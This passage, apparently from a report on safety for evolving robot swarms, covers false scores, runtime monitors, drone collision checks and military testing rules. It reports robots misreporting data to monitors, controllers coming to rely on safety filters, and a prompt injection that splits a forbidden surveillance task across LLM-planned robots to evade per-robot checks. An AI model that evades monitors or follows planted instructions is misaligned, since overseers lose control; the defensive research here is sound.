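The discussion so far assumes that robots report accurate scores. A robot that has a jammed counter or has been captured by an attacker may report a high score for a useless controller. How far the damage spreads depends on how the other robots select genomes. A robot that always takes the highest-scoring genome will choose one with a false top score every time. The strong selection that worked best for Fernández Pérez and colleagues is therefore also the most vulnerable to false scores. O'Dowd and colleagues suggest that the receiving robot test each genome in its own simulator instead of relying on the reported score.

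Authentication, which verifies who sent a message, keeps outsiders from adding genomes, but it doesn't show whether a genome is any good. MIST Lab encrypts its software updates so that a robot needs the previous version of the software to read the next one. This roughly doubled the size of the updates, and a robot that misses one update cannot read the next. Encryption also does little against a captured robot, which already holds the software and any keys.

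Robots therefore also need a way to judge the content. In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology*, Pacheco, De Vos and colleagues (2024) tested several defences on 15 simulated robots. The robots used federated learning, not evolution, to learn to predict one another's paths. Each robot trained its own copy of a neural network with 2,848 weights, and the swarm averaged the copies into a shared network. A single faulty robot that submitted random weights stopped the shared network from learning.

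The robots kept their records on a blockchain, a shared ledger of which every robot holds a copy. A program on the ledger applied three defences:

- **Outlier rejection:** it refused any network whose weights differed from the shared ones by more than 0.05 on average, five times the usual difference.
- **Participation tokens:** each robot started with 21 tokens and paid 5 for each submission. It lost them if the ledger rejected the network, so four rejections in a row excluded it.
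- **Ranking:** the program compared the accepted networks and gave more tokens back to robots whose networks had changed by a typical amount.

With these defences, the swarm learned even when seven of the 15 robots submitted random weights, though more slowly because fewer robots contributed. Robots that submitted plausible networks without doing any training were harder to stop. When they sent back the previous shared network, the ranking penalised them reliably only if there were no more than three. When they guessed the likely next version, they earned more tokens than the honest robots. Pacheco and colleagues warn that such robots could gain a majority of the tokens and then manipulate the shared network together.

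The ledger grew to about 100 MB in 5,000 seconds. At that rate, it would fill a robot's 16 GB memory card in just over nine days. This may be acceptable for a short mission, but smaller robots have less memory, and every robot must also receive and send all this data.

These defences would need changes before they could protect genome exchange. Federated learning is designed to give all the robots the same network, while evolution needs them to differ. A strict outlier rule would reject novel controllers along with faulty ones. It could also reject a good controller that behaves identically to an accepted one, because listing the same neurons in a different order can make the two networks' weights look very different.

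An average difference can miss dangerous changes too. If one of the 2,848 weights changes by 4, the average changes by only 0.0014, far below the limit of 0.05. Small permitted steps can also add up, as twenty steps of 0.05 in the same direction move the weights by an average of 1. Limiting the distance from a fixed, tested controller would prevent this drift, but would also restrict how far the swarm could ever adapt.

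Even if a ledger blocks nothing, it could show which robot sent a bad genome and which robots received it, provided the robots recorded every exchange.

### User feedback

A person can also take part in selection through interactive evolution, in which a user watches candidates and marks the good and bad ones. This is useful when nobody can write a formula for what the user wants. But if a swarm tries 6,000 controllers an hour, a user who needs ten seconds for each can judge only 360 of them, or 6%.

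Bredeche and colleagues suggest using interactive evolution to build surrogate models of what users want. A surrogate model learns from a limited number of judgements and then predicts how the user would judge other controllers. This makes human feedback practical for a large swarm. But the model becomes another fitness function, and evolution may find behaviour that scores well on it but that the user would hate, so the user would need to keep checking some of the highest-scoring controllers.

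Feedback can also come too late, because other robots may have copied and mutated the genome behind a behaviour before a user rejects it. The swarm would need a family tree like those described earlier to find that genome's descendants.

### Freezing and rollback

If the swarm starts to behave badly, an operator may want to stop it from learning. A freeze command makes every robot keep its current controller and ignore new genomes. The software is then stable enough to examine, but not necessarily safe. Some robots will be partway through the first trial of a new mutation, and the freeze would leave them running that untested controller. The mixture of controllers across the swarm at that moment is probably untested as well.

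Rollback restores an earlier controller. If every robot stores a copy of the tested starting controller, the swarm can return to it without downloading anything. The evidence from before deployment then applies again, but only if the robots and the site have not changed, and they may well have. A robot that has adapted to a slow wheel would go back to driving in circles, so the operator may have to choose between a controller with good test results and one that currently works. Keeping several earlier versions gives more choice but uses more memory and requires records of how each performed.

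Neither command works on a robot that does not receive it. If each of fifty robots has a 95% chance of receiving a message, the chance that all of them do is only 8%. Sending the message three times raises this to 99.4% if the failures are independent, but they often are not, because a robot behind a thick wall may miss all three.

Robots can pass the command on to one another, but a faulty robot may fail to relay it. *Airmed* (2020) addresses this problem for networks of simple devices, not robots. In its example, an infected device drops an update, so two healthy devices beyond it never receive the update. Each device therefore regularly checks its own software. When the infected device detects a fault, it downloads the current version from a neighbour and then passes the update on. An evolving robot could check its fixed software in this way, including its safety layer and its evolutionary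 algorithm, but not its evolved controller, because there is no correct version to compare it with.

A robot that missed a rollback can also undo it. Once the other robots resume learning, that robot may send them the genome that caused the trouble, and selection may favour it again. One remedy is to number each restart and include the number in every message. Robots would reject genomes with an old number, and a robot that received a newer number from a trusted source would also restore its tested controller.

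Designers could also reverse the default, so that a robot may learn only if it has received permission within, say, the last ten minutes. A robot that lost contact would stop learning without the operator having to reach it. This is much safer than relying on a stop command. However, one of the main reasons for letting a swarm evolve is to help it adapt when nobody can reach it, and under this rule it would stop adapting after ten minutes without contact.

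## Safety checks that run during the mission

Engineers can let an evolved controller output any command and check that command just before it reaches the motors. This is called runtime assurance. Unlike freezing a swarm or rolling it back, it doesn't change which controllers the robots run. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016. The jet lost more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds before an automatic system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, saving the pilot. The system would have done the same if a faulty autopilot had caused the dive, which is why engineers also want such checks for software they cannot verify.

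### The Simplex design

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running.

An untrusted controller does the task. In an evolving swarm, this would be whichever controller the robot has just loaded. A monitor predicts the effect of its next command. A simple, verified backup controller does only enough to keep the robot safe, such as braking. A switching rule determines which of the two controllers drives the motors:

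```
at every control step:
    get the untrusted controller's command
    predict the robot's state after that command
    if the backup could still keep the robot safe from there:
        send the command to the motors
    otherwise:
        send the backup's command instead
```

It is not enough for the robot to be clear of obstacles after the next step, because it may already be going too fast to stop. For a robot driving straight at a wall:

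```
highest safe speed = √(2 × braking rate × distance to the wall)
```

If the robot can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, it may drive at 1 metre per second when it is 50 cm from the wall.

If the robot starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, every command that passes the check leads to another such state, and so does every command from the backup. The robot therefore never reaches a state where it is too late to brake. This argument does not depend on how the untrusted controller works, so engineers need not repeat the verification when that controller changes, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. This is a large advantage for a swarm that loads 6,000 new controllers an hour.

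The guarantee covers only what the monitor checks, so a robot that never moves passes. Engineers also have to verify the monitor and the backup, and should keep both out of the genome. Hobbs and colleagues add that even with runtime assurance, engineers still need some confidence in the untrusted controller.

The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that lets outsiders submit programs for a group of small wheeled robots, uses a similar approach. Checking every program beforehand would take the staff too long, so a fixed filter makes the smallest change to each command that will prevent a collision. The robots work in a small arena where a motion-capture system tracks their positions, which makes collisions much easier to prevent than they would be outdoors.

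A monitor can also be too cautious. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the freedom Simplex leaves the untrusted controller depends on how precisely engineers can certify the states from which the backup works. If engineers can prove only half of a robot's true braking rate, its speed limit 50 cm from the wall falls from 1 to 0.71 metres per second. Jäger and colleagues propose calculating the safe region for the current situation and switching between several backups.

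Designers must also specify when the untrusted controller regains control of the motors. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design it never does. An evolving swarm with that design would lose its working robots one by one as their backups took over. Phan and colleagues instead retrain the untrusted network after it proposes an unsafe command, then return control to it. An evolving robot could similarly discard a genome that had triggered the backup.

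### Keeping robots apart without a central computer

Unlike a wall, another robot may move while the first is braking. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, give every robot its own monitor and backup controller, and split the responsibility for each pair equally between the two robots.

In a simplified example, two robots face each other 4 metres apart and must stay at least 1 metre apart. That leaves 3 metres of braking room, so each may use 1.5 metres. Neither needs information about the other's planned movements. The drawback is that a robot approaching a parked neighbour may still use only its own half.

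Each monitor checks whether the worst action either robot could take in the next time step could make a collision unavoidable. If so, the robot switches to its backup controller. It switches back only when the pair would stay safe for several steps, so that it doesn't flick between the two controllers. Mehmood and colleagues prove that these local checks keep the whole group safe.

Because the monitors are designed for the worst case, the proof would still apply if the robots ran different evolved controllers. But it holds only if all the robots use the scheme, have the same physical characteristics and measure their neighbours' positions and speeds accurately, and if the group starts in a safe state. If a robot's brake is failing, the proof no longer holds for that robot or its neighbours, whatever controller it runs.

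### Eight drones that broadcast their predicted paths

The most useful outdoor evidence comes from *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, in which Phillips, Tran and Bradley describe a collision check for eight small quadrotors. Each drone calculates its reachable set, meaning all the states it could get into over the next 4 seconds. The drones repeat the following steps every half second:

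1. Each drone takes its current position and velocity and allows for 1.5 metres of GPS error.
2. It calculates a box that should contain its path over the next 4 seconds. It begins with one coarse calculation and repeats it with smaller time steps, which usually shrinks the box, until it has used about 5 thousandths of a second.
3. It broadcasts the box with a time stamp.
4. When it receives another drone's box, it discards the box if it has expired and otherwise checks whether it overlaps its own.
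5. If the boxes overlap, the drone brakes and hovers until the ground station gives the all-clear.

For example, a drone flying east at 10 metres per second, the top speed in these tests, has a box that stretches from 1.5 metres behind it to 41.5 metres ahead, ignoring the extra allowance for errors in its speed. If another drone flies straight towards it at the same speed, their boxes begin to overlap when the drones are 83 metres apart.

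A complete check took about 500 to 520 milliseconds, of which broadcasting took roughly 300 to 500 milliseconds. The calculations were very quick. Two drones approaching each other at top speed would get about 10 metres closer during one check.

Phillips and colleagues made 140 drone flights outdoors, including six with all eight drones in the air. The drones followed a target on the ground until the ground station deliberately ordered them all to the same point at the same altitude. The system detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened. At that moment, two drones flying towards each other at top speed, a closing speed of 20 metres per second, would be 64 metres apart, or 32 metres if one were hovering.

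The system avoided every collision, but by the 3/n rule, 140 successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 2%. The true upper bound is probably higher, because drones in the same flight shared a radio network and received the same order, so their successes were not independent. An engineer also cannot tell from the average warning how short the shortest one was.

Few other teams have flown enough drones outdoors for a comparison. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers from five years of four robotics and control conferences, and only 1%, or about three papers, tested more than three drones outdoors.

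### What the drone results depend on

The box is reliable only if the prediction of the drone's movement is accurate. The equation from Phillips and colleagues assumes that the drone keeps its current velocity. A hovering drone that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared covers 1.5 metres in the first second and 6 metres in two, so it soon leaves the box it broadcast. The next check corrects the box, but gives less warning. The drones in these flights ran fixed software. If a swarm evolved more abrupt manoeuvres, engineers would have to make the boxes larger, for instance by assuming the worst action, as Mehmood and colleagues do.

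The check also relies on the GPS error staying within the 1.5 metre allowance. Near tall buildings, where signals bounce off walls, the error can be much larger, so a drone could be outside the box drawn around its estimated position and the check could wrongly treat it as safe. A larger allowance everywhere would cause more false alarms and prevent the drones from flying close together.

Radio was the biggest practical problem. On average, each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. Phillips and colleagues calculate that if a drone sends five messages before a possible collision, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. The messages must also arrive early enough, which limits the time between checks:

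```
longest time between checks = (prediction time − broadcast time) / 4
```

(The paper prints a plus sign in place of the minus, but its derivation gives a minus.) With a prediction time of 4 seconds and a broadcast time of half a second, the limit is 0.875 seconds, so checking every half second is enough. But in the second phase of the experiments, the slowest broadcasts took between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds, depending on the drone. At 2.8 seconds, the limit falls to 0.3 seconds. Only three messages sent half a second apart could then arrive in time, which reduces the chance of receiving at least one to 94%, assuming that losses are independent.

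The number of drones matters for the same reason. Phillips and colleagues estimate that each onboard computer could handle 3,968 drones, but the radio network would fail with far fewer. Eight drones send 16 messages a second, and fifty would send 100 over the same kind of shared channel.

The field tests also exposed a fault in the checker. In the first phase, calculating a box sometimes took about 16 milliseconds when the designers had allowed 5, because the program started another round whenever any time remained. They corrected this before the second phase. Their simulator modelled a perfect radio network, so the lost messages could not have shown up in simulation.

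### When the backup causes trouble

Braking and hovering is a sensible backup for one quadrotor in open air, but it may not be for fifty. Other backups have similar problems. One drone can safely fly back to its launch point, but if a gust triggers that backup in fifty drones at once, they all converge on the same place. If the backup is to land immediately, some drones may come down on others below them.

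The designers of the F-16 system put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. The system must not activate during aerial refuelling, presumably because a sudden pull-up beside a tanker could cause a collision.

An accident in Melbourne shows why hovering may not be safe for long. In July 2023, an operator launched 500 drones for a light show over the harbour. The drones followed pre-programmed paths and were not a swarm in the sense used here. Shortly after launch, they met winds beyond their published limit, which triggered collisions and technical errors, according to *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* by the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator. While a number of drones were holding position, the ground computer lost contact with almost 400, and most of these descended into the water. The operator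 lost 427 drones. A hovering drone still needs a charged battery and tolerable wind, and the same wind can stop many drones from hovering safely at once.

Robots can also stay safe but fail to complete their task. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) analyses robots that stop before reaching their goals because every move towards a goal would bring them too close to another robot. For example, two robots that meet head-on in a corridor may wait for each other indefinitely. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) says that the problem is more pronounced in larger groups and that robots nudged out of a deadlock may fall back into it.

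*Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) reports that a robot's safety constraints can conflict, leaving the filter with no command it can permit. This can happen in crowds, where a robot may need to brake for a neighbour in front and speed up for one behind. A proof that assumes a safe command always exists then no longer applies.

*LIVEPOINT* (2025) combines a collision filter with small changes of speed to break deadlocks, and proves that a suitable change exists if no two robots have the same velocity. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks the backup's output at run time, so the backup doesn't have to be proved safe in advance. Its case studies include coordinating several robots. This method could help a swarm whose safe manoeuvre depends on the positions of all its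 robots, but it still needs a backup that usually finds such a manoeuvre.

### What local checks miss

A robot can use its own sensors and messages to check its distance from its neighbours. It can also check that it stays inside a boundary, but if the boundary is misplaced, the robot can pass this check and still be in the wrong place. At a drone show in Orlando in December 2024, where a falling drone injured a boy, the show's position was rotated by 7 degrees. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Missing flight path file led to loss of control*, which summarises the US investigators' preliminary report, this allowed the outer boundary to be too close to the crowd. A rotation of 7 degrees moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres.

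Other requirements concern the swarm as a whole. If ten robots have to search 100 squares and each searches ten, they might cover the whole area or all search the same ten squares. Each robot's own record would look equally good in both cases.

Similarly, a separation rule doesn't stop a swarm from massing on one target. Fifty robots that keep 2 metres apart can still fit within a circle with a radius of about 7.5 metres. A robot on one side with a sensing range of 5 metres would detect only some of the others, and its monitor would report no violation. A robot also can't check the 10% limit on idle robots in Abeywickrama and colleagues' coat-storage example by itself, because whether it may stand still depends on how many others are doing so.

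Someone has to define a measure for the whole group, such as the share of squares searched or the number of robots within 10 metres of any target, and collect enough reports to calculate it. The robots could pass counts to one another, but each would act on old information, and some might count the same robot twice.

### Checking the mission as a whole

Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, designed a monitor for this kind of problem. ("ISR" stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.) In their surveillance swarm, language models plan what each aircraft or ground vehicle should do, and conventional controllers steer. The checks have three levels:

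- **Robot:** has it entered a forbidden area, used the wrong sensor or transmitted too much?
- **Squad:** are too many robots in one zone, or are two doing the same job?
- **Mission:** has the swarm covered its sectors, exceeded its total radio limit or jointly done something forbidden?

In the main scenario, the swarm is not allowed to assemble a complete profile of a protected site without approval. An attacker plants a note instructing the language models to divide the work. One robot records the site's coordinates, another takes pictures, a third collects communications information and a fourth maps the access routes. Each robot passes its own checks, but the mission monitor finds all four pieces and identifies the robots responsible.

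The total radio limit works in the same way. Each robot may send up to 500 bytes, and the whole swarm may send up to 900. If four robots send 300 bytes each, every robot is within its own limit, but their total of 1,200 bytes exceeds the swarm's limit.

A monitor that depends on reports can easily treat missing reports as a sign that nothing is wrong. Kekatos and colleagues therefore number the reports so that the monitor can detect gaps, and they run an independent clock so that it can detect when a robot has stopped reporting. If evidence is missing, the result changes from "no violation" to "unknown". In tests of the main scenario with one lost report and one jammed robot, an ordinary central monitor wrongly gave the all-clear three times, while the new monitor never did.

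The same principle could help an evolving swarm. If fewer than 5 of 50 robots may be idle, a simple rule would be:

```
violation       if at least 5 robots report that they are idle
no violation    if idle robots + missing robots < 5
unknown         otherwise
```

If 47 robots report and one is idle, the swarm meets the limit even if the three missing robots are idle too. If only 40 report and three are idle, nobody can tell. (Kekatos and colleagues are stricter and treat any missing evidence as a reason to withhold the all-clear.)

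A longer wait before treating a robot as missing reduces false warnings but delays detection of real jamming. In 300 simulated missions with irregular communications, waiting 2 seconds produced about 2.9 false warnings per mission. Waiting 5 seconds reduced this to about 0.5, and real jamming was detected after about 4 seconds. Waiting 10 seconds removed the false warnings but delayed detection to about 9 seconds.

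The team ran the experiments without physical robots, using a simple mission generator and then four simulated copters with realistic flight dynamics. The message-handling software was real. It processed 1,000 reports with a median delay of 3.7 milliseconds, which rose to 42 milliseconds when the researchers made the link drop 10% of messages. Real language models also produced the divided task, some more readily than others. The experiments are good evidence that the logic works, but they do not show how often a field radio network would leave the answer at "unknown".

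The monitor also depends on accurate reports from the robots. In an additional experiment, robots that had sent 1,200 bytes reported only 800, which was within the limit, and an independent radio receiver was needed to detect the false reports. Reporting software should therefore stay outside the genome, like the safety layer. The monitor also finds only violations that somebody has defined. If evolution produces a harmful collective behaviour that no rule covers, every level may report no violations.

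Detecting a violation doesn't stop it, so someone has to choose a response, such as a freeze or a rollback. If a swarm loses contact with its mission monitor, its local collision checks still run, but nobody is checking whether it is doing the right job.

### Learning to rely on the monitor

Kaiser and Hamann's stationary robots had come to rely on their safety rule, and a controller that learns under a monitor may come to rely on it too. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) measured this by training 880 simulated agents and testing them with the monitor on and off. The agents worked alone and learned by reinforcement learning, not evolution, to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Some lost points during training whenever the monitor intervened.

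The table shows how often they succeeded with one of the learning algorithms and a Simplex monitor that simulated the backup's path before each decision.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
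| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, agents trained without a penalty did very well until the researchers switched off the monitor. Adding a penalty made agents less dependent on the monitor but lowered their success with it on. In three-dimensional docking, the penalty reduced dependence and raised success with the monitor on. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence forms only sometimes, and partly by chance, since agents trained the same way from different random starts could turn out differently.

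Agents trained without a monitor, but penalized for breaking the safety rules, were consistently among the best. This method is of little use to a robot that learns in the field, because the robot would have to break the rules to learn from the penalties. When training has to be safe throughout, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a monitor and penalizing the agent when the monitor intervenes. Of the monitors tested, a Simplex monitor with a safe region calculated in advance worked best. They think Simplex does well because it intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the agent more room to explore.

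Some adaptation to the monitor is useful, because a controller works better when it does not constantly conflict with the monitor. In *FAITH* (2026), agents performed their tasks worse, and were slightly less safe, when training did not account for how the safety filter would change their actions. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the monitor and its penalty made a simulated quadrotor and a cart balancing a pole much less stable.

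Depending on the monitor becomes dangerous when it can fail. Suppose a collision check misses 1% of dangerous approaches, about the rate Phillips and colleagues calculated for five messages. If each of fifty robots makes one dangerous approach an hour, the check will miss one every two hours on average. If evolution produces controllers that drive straight at their neighbours and rely on the backup to brake, each robot might make 20 dangerous approaches an hour. The check would then miss ten an hour, even though it is as reliable as before.

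Embodied evolution could easily favour such controllers. A robot that never slows down on its own may collect more objects and meet more robots, so its genome spreads unless interventions lower its score. Designers could subtract a penalty for each intervention, as Hamilton and colleagues did. But a robot in a crowd triggers its monitor more often even if it drives carefully, so the penalty might favour robots that avoid others, and those robots pass on fewer genomes.

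Engineers would have to test the penalty on complete evolutionary runs. During the mission, they could also record how often each monitor intervenes. If the count rose while the site stayed the same, it would be an early warning that the robots were crowding together or that their controllers were starting to rely on the monitors.

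## Military practice and the rules on systems that keep learning

No military swarm is publicly known to evolve its own controllers in operation, though a secret programme could exist. As far as reporting and official documents from 2025 and 2026 show, military swarms run software that engineers wrote or trained beforehand, and changes reach the drones as updates.

### What armed forces use now

Ukraine has probably gone furthest in using drone swarms in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from a company called Swarmer in more than 100 operations. In a typical operation, a reconnaissance drone flew with two drones that carried small bombs. Soldiers chose the search zone and gave permission to attack, and the drones determined which of them would release its bomb and when. This coordination doesn't require learning in the field,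 because a fixed controller can produce a different decision on every flight. Choi and colleagues' drones, for example, flew round new obstacles with a frozen network.

The learning takes place between flights. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of drone footage for training AI models. Engineers can train a new network on such recordings, test it and send it to the drones. In the US Navy's Project AMMO, engineers similarly retrain the recognition software for underwater vehicles on data from earlier missions and then load the new version.

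Other plans are at an earlier stage. Peck (2026) reports in *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security* that the Air Force is still looking for AI-controlled swarms to protect its bases. Thomas (2026) writes in *Synthetic and federated training* that militaries are increasingly considering real-time learning on the battlefield.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) has a chapter on "dynamic learning", its term for systems modifying their algorithms while deployed. It describes the resulting challenges as "not yet widespread". This wording does not rule out that a few American systems already learn in use, but the chapter names none.

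Militaries have a reason to want systems that keep learning. An enemy who discovers that a drone always climbs when it loses its radio link can wait for it at the higher altitude. The guidebook counts not using dynamic learning as a risk too, because a system that never changes may be easier to exploit.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, such as weapons that defend a base against sudden attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment. An armed version of the Air Force's base-security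 swarm might qualify for this exemption.

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover a swarm used only for observation. The Department of Defense guidebook still recommends applying its principles to all autonomous systems as good practice.

Before fielding, a weapon has to go through realistic tests, which must include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". This is a sensible demand for a swarm. After the initial operational tests, the Department of Defense directive deals with further changes as follows:

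1. Testers check that the change has not degraded critical safety features, using simulation and automated tools where they can.
2. They look for new "operating states".
3. If the Pentagon's director of operational testing so orders, each new or revised state gets tests of its own.
4. If the change affects which states can follow one another, the whole system may need new operational tests.

None of this mentions machine learning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, which explains the policy to members of Congress, says a system would have to go through testing again after any change to its operating state, "for example, due to machine learning". This reading is reasonable but stricter than the directive, which leaves much to the testing director's discretion.

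The amount of retesting then depends on what counts as an operating state, which the directive defines as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system. Taken literally, this could include the weights of a neural network, which are a vector. Every new genome would then create a new state, and the swarm of fifty robots in the earlier examples would produce 6,000 of them an hour, which would make embodied evolution impossible to test. If an operating state instead means something like "searching" or "returning to base", a swarm could replace every controller it has without entering a new state, and nearly all embodied evolution would not trigger this part of the retesting.

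The rule on senior approval has a similar gap. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms differ so much that they fall "outside the scope of what was previously approved". Three senior officials can't review a controller every 0.6 seconds, but they could in principle approve a range of behaviour at the start, so that learning within that range would need no new approval. The text neither provides for this nor rules it out.

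Before a weapon is fielded, tests must also show that people can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement suits engineers' updates much better than evolution, because a correction might not last in an evolving swarm. If the fitness function still rewards the bad behaviour, the robots may evolve it again, so engineers would also have to repair the fitness function or add a limit.

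The directive also calls for technologies that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre (2023), who annotated the text for the Center for a New American Security, notes that this language was new in 2023 and connects it to deep neural networks, which are often hard to explain. The readable behaviour trees of Jones and colleagues would be easier to audit and explain than evolved networks.

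*Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper, explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to this policy within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, so anyone planning a programme should check which version is in force. The CSIS paper argues that the update should treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. *Trump’s AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the week of the deadline, argues in effect that better definitions won't be enough and that developers should hard-code human control. For an evolving swarm, that would mean keeping the human's controls outside the genome.

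The policy also faces conflicting pressures. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the secretary of defense ordered in January 2026 that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, implying that the department would reconsider earlier restraints. Senators Coons and Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that would put into law requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons.

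### Test manuals that leave learning for later

More detailed documents explain how to meet the directive's testing goals. The most important for operational tests is the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It covers neural networks and "adaptive algorithms", with a focus on supervised learning, but doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI". The department intends to extend the manual to these once test procedures for them mature.

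Embodied evolution could fall on either side of this line, because it is an adaptive algorithm but is much closer to reinforcement learning than to supervised learning. A programme manager who wanted to avoid the manual would have a good argument for doing so, but would then have no equivalent procedure to follow.

Parts of the manual assume that learning ends. For example, its test datasets are used to assess a model "when intended learning is complete". Other parts would suit a swarm that keeps learning quite well. Test plans must specify when, how and how often models are trained, and whether they are trained during the tests. Testers must also characterise emergent behaviour as the system learns from operational data, and support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode.

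The Department of Defense guidebook illustrates dynamic learning with an autonomous vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers might barely notice the change, and it could even look like an improvement until a mission took the vehicle across brown soil. The guidebook concludes that test results give only a "snapshot" of a system that learns. It also warns that a system may forget how to handle rare but important situations because common ones dominate its experience, much as Leuzzi and colleagues' simulated swarm forgot how to collect red boxes.

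To deal with this, the guidebook recommends nine methods, including continuous testing, runtime assurance and testing after the military has accepted the system. Formal verification is not on the list, although the guidebook recommends it for the more general problem of covering enough test conditions. The omission makes sense, because proofs about swarms work poorly when the controllers change.

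Updates already make testing difficult, even for systems that do not learn in the field. In its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense (2025) notes that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests. On its website, the department's developmental testing office calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past" for machine learning, and it wants testing to continue after fielding. This is realistic when engineers release a new version every few weeks, but for the statistical reasons given earlier, no test programme could keep up with a robot that changes its controller every 30 seconds.

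### When does a learned change make a weapon new?

Many states also have a legal duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Department of Defense directive requires legal reviews when the department buys or modifies an autonomous weapon.

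Article 36 does not define "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps interpret the laws of war, published *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* in 2006. The guide advises states to also review existing weapons after a modification that alters their function, and weapons that have changed since passing a review. This works well when a person decides to modify a weapon and can consult a lawyer first, but nobody makes that decision when a swarm evolves.

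One workable rule would be to require a new legal review whenever a change undermines a fact the lawyers relied on. Suppose they approved an armed swarm because it mistook civilian vehicles for military ones in no more than 1 case in 1,000. If the drones evolve a smoother way of turning, that figure probably still holds. If they evolve to approach from higher up, where their cameras pick up less detail, the rate might rise to 1 in 50 even though the recognition software has stayed the same. A rule that required a new review only when the recognition software changed would not cover this case.

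A weapon can also acquire a new use without any modification. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings. When operators needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out techniques for using the same bomb. A lawyer could ask the operators whether their techniques were a new method of warfare. If a swarm evolved a new way of using its weapons, people might not notice until an analyst looked at the recordings afterwards.

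Lawyers could instead do a single review before deployment, covering the learning process and the limits on what it can produce. That would be consistent with Article 36 if the limits were tight enough for the lawyers to decide whether any permitted behaviour would be unlawful. Without such limits, they wouldn't know which behaviours they were reviewing. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which kind of review a state had done, because Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews.

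### The Red Cross position and the Geneva talks

The ICRC wants new binding rules as well as reviews. *ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) recommends banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It recommends limits on the rest, including on their targets, where and how long they operate, and the situations in which armed forces use them.

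The first of these bans concerns a weapon's effects, so learning in the field would not automatically violate it. A swarm could change its flying style every minute and still have predictable effects if a separate, fixed mechanism kept it inside a small area that contained only tanks. But an evolving swarm without such a mechanism would be a clear candidate for the ban, since nobody can predict which controllers it will be running after an hour. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the American directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons.

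The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (copy published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan) is an international text that explicitly covers "self-learning or continuously updating" military systems. Under the declaration, states should ensure that the critical safety features of such systems have not been degraded, "through processes such as monitoring". They should also be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

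This clause accepts that militaries may use self-learning systems, and it protects only safety features. A surveillance swarm that evolved to search badly would comply as long as its collision avoidance and off switch still worked. The declaration isn't legally binding. Fifty-eight states had endorsed it when the Department of Defense wrote its guidebook, but China, Russia, India and Iran had not.

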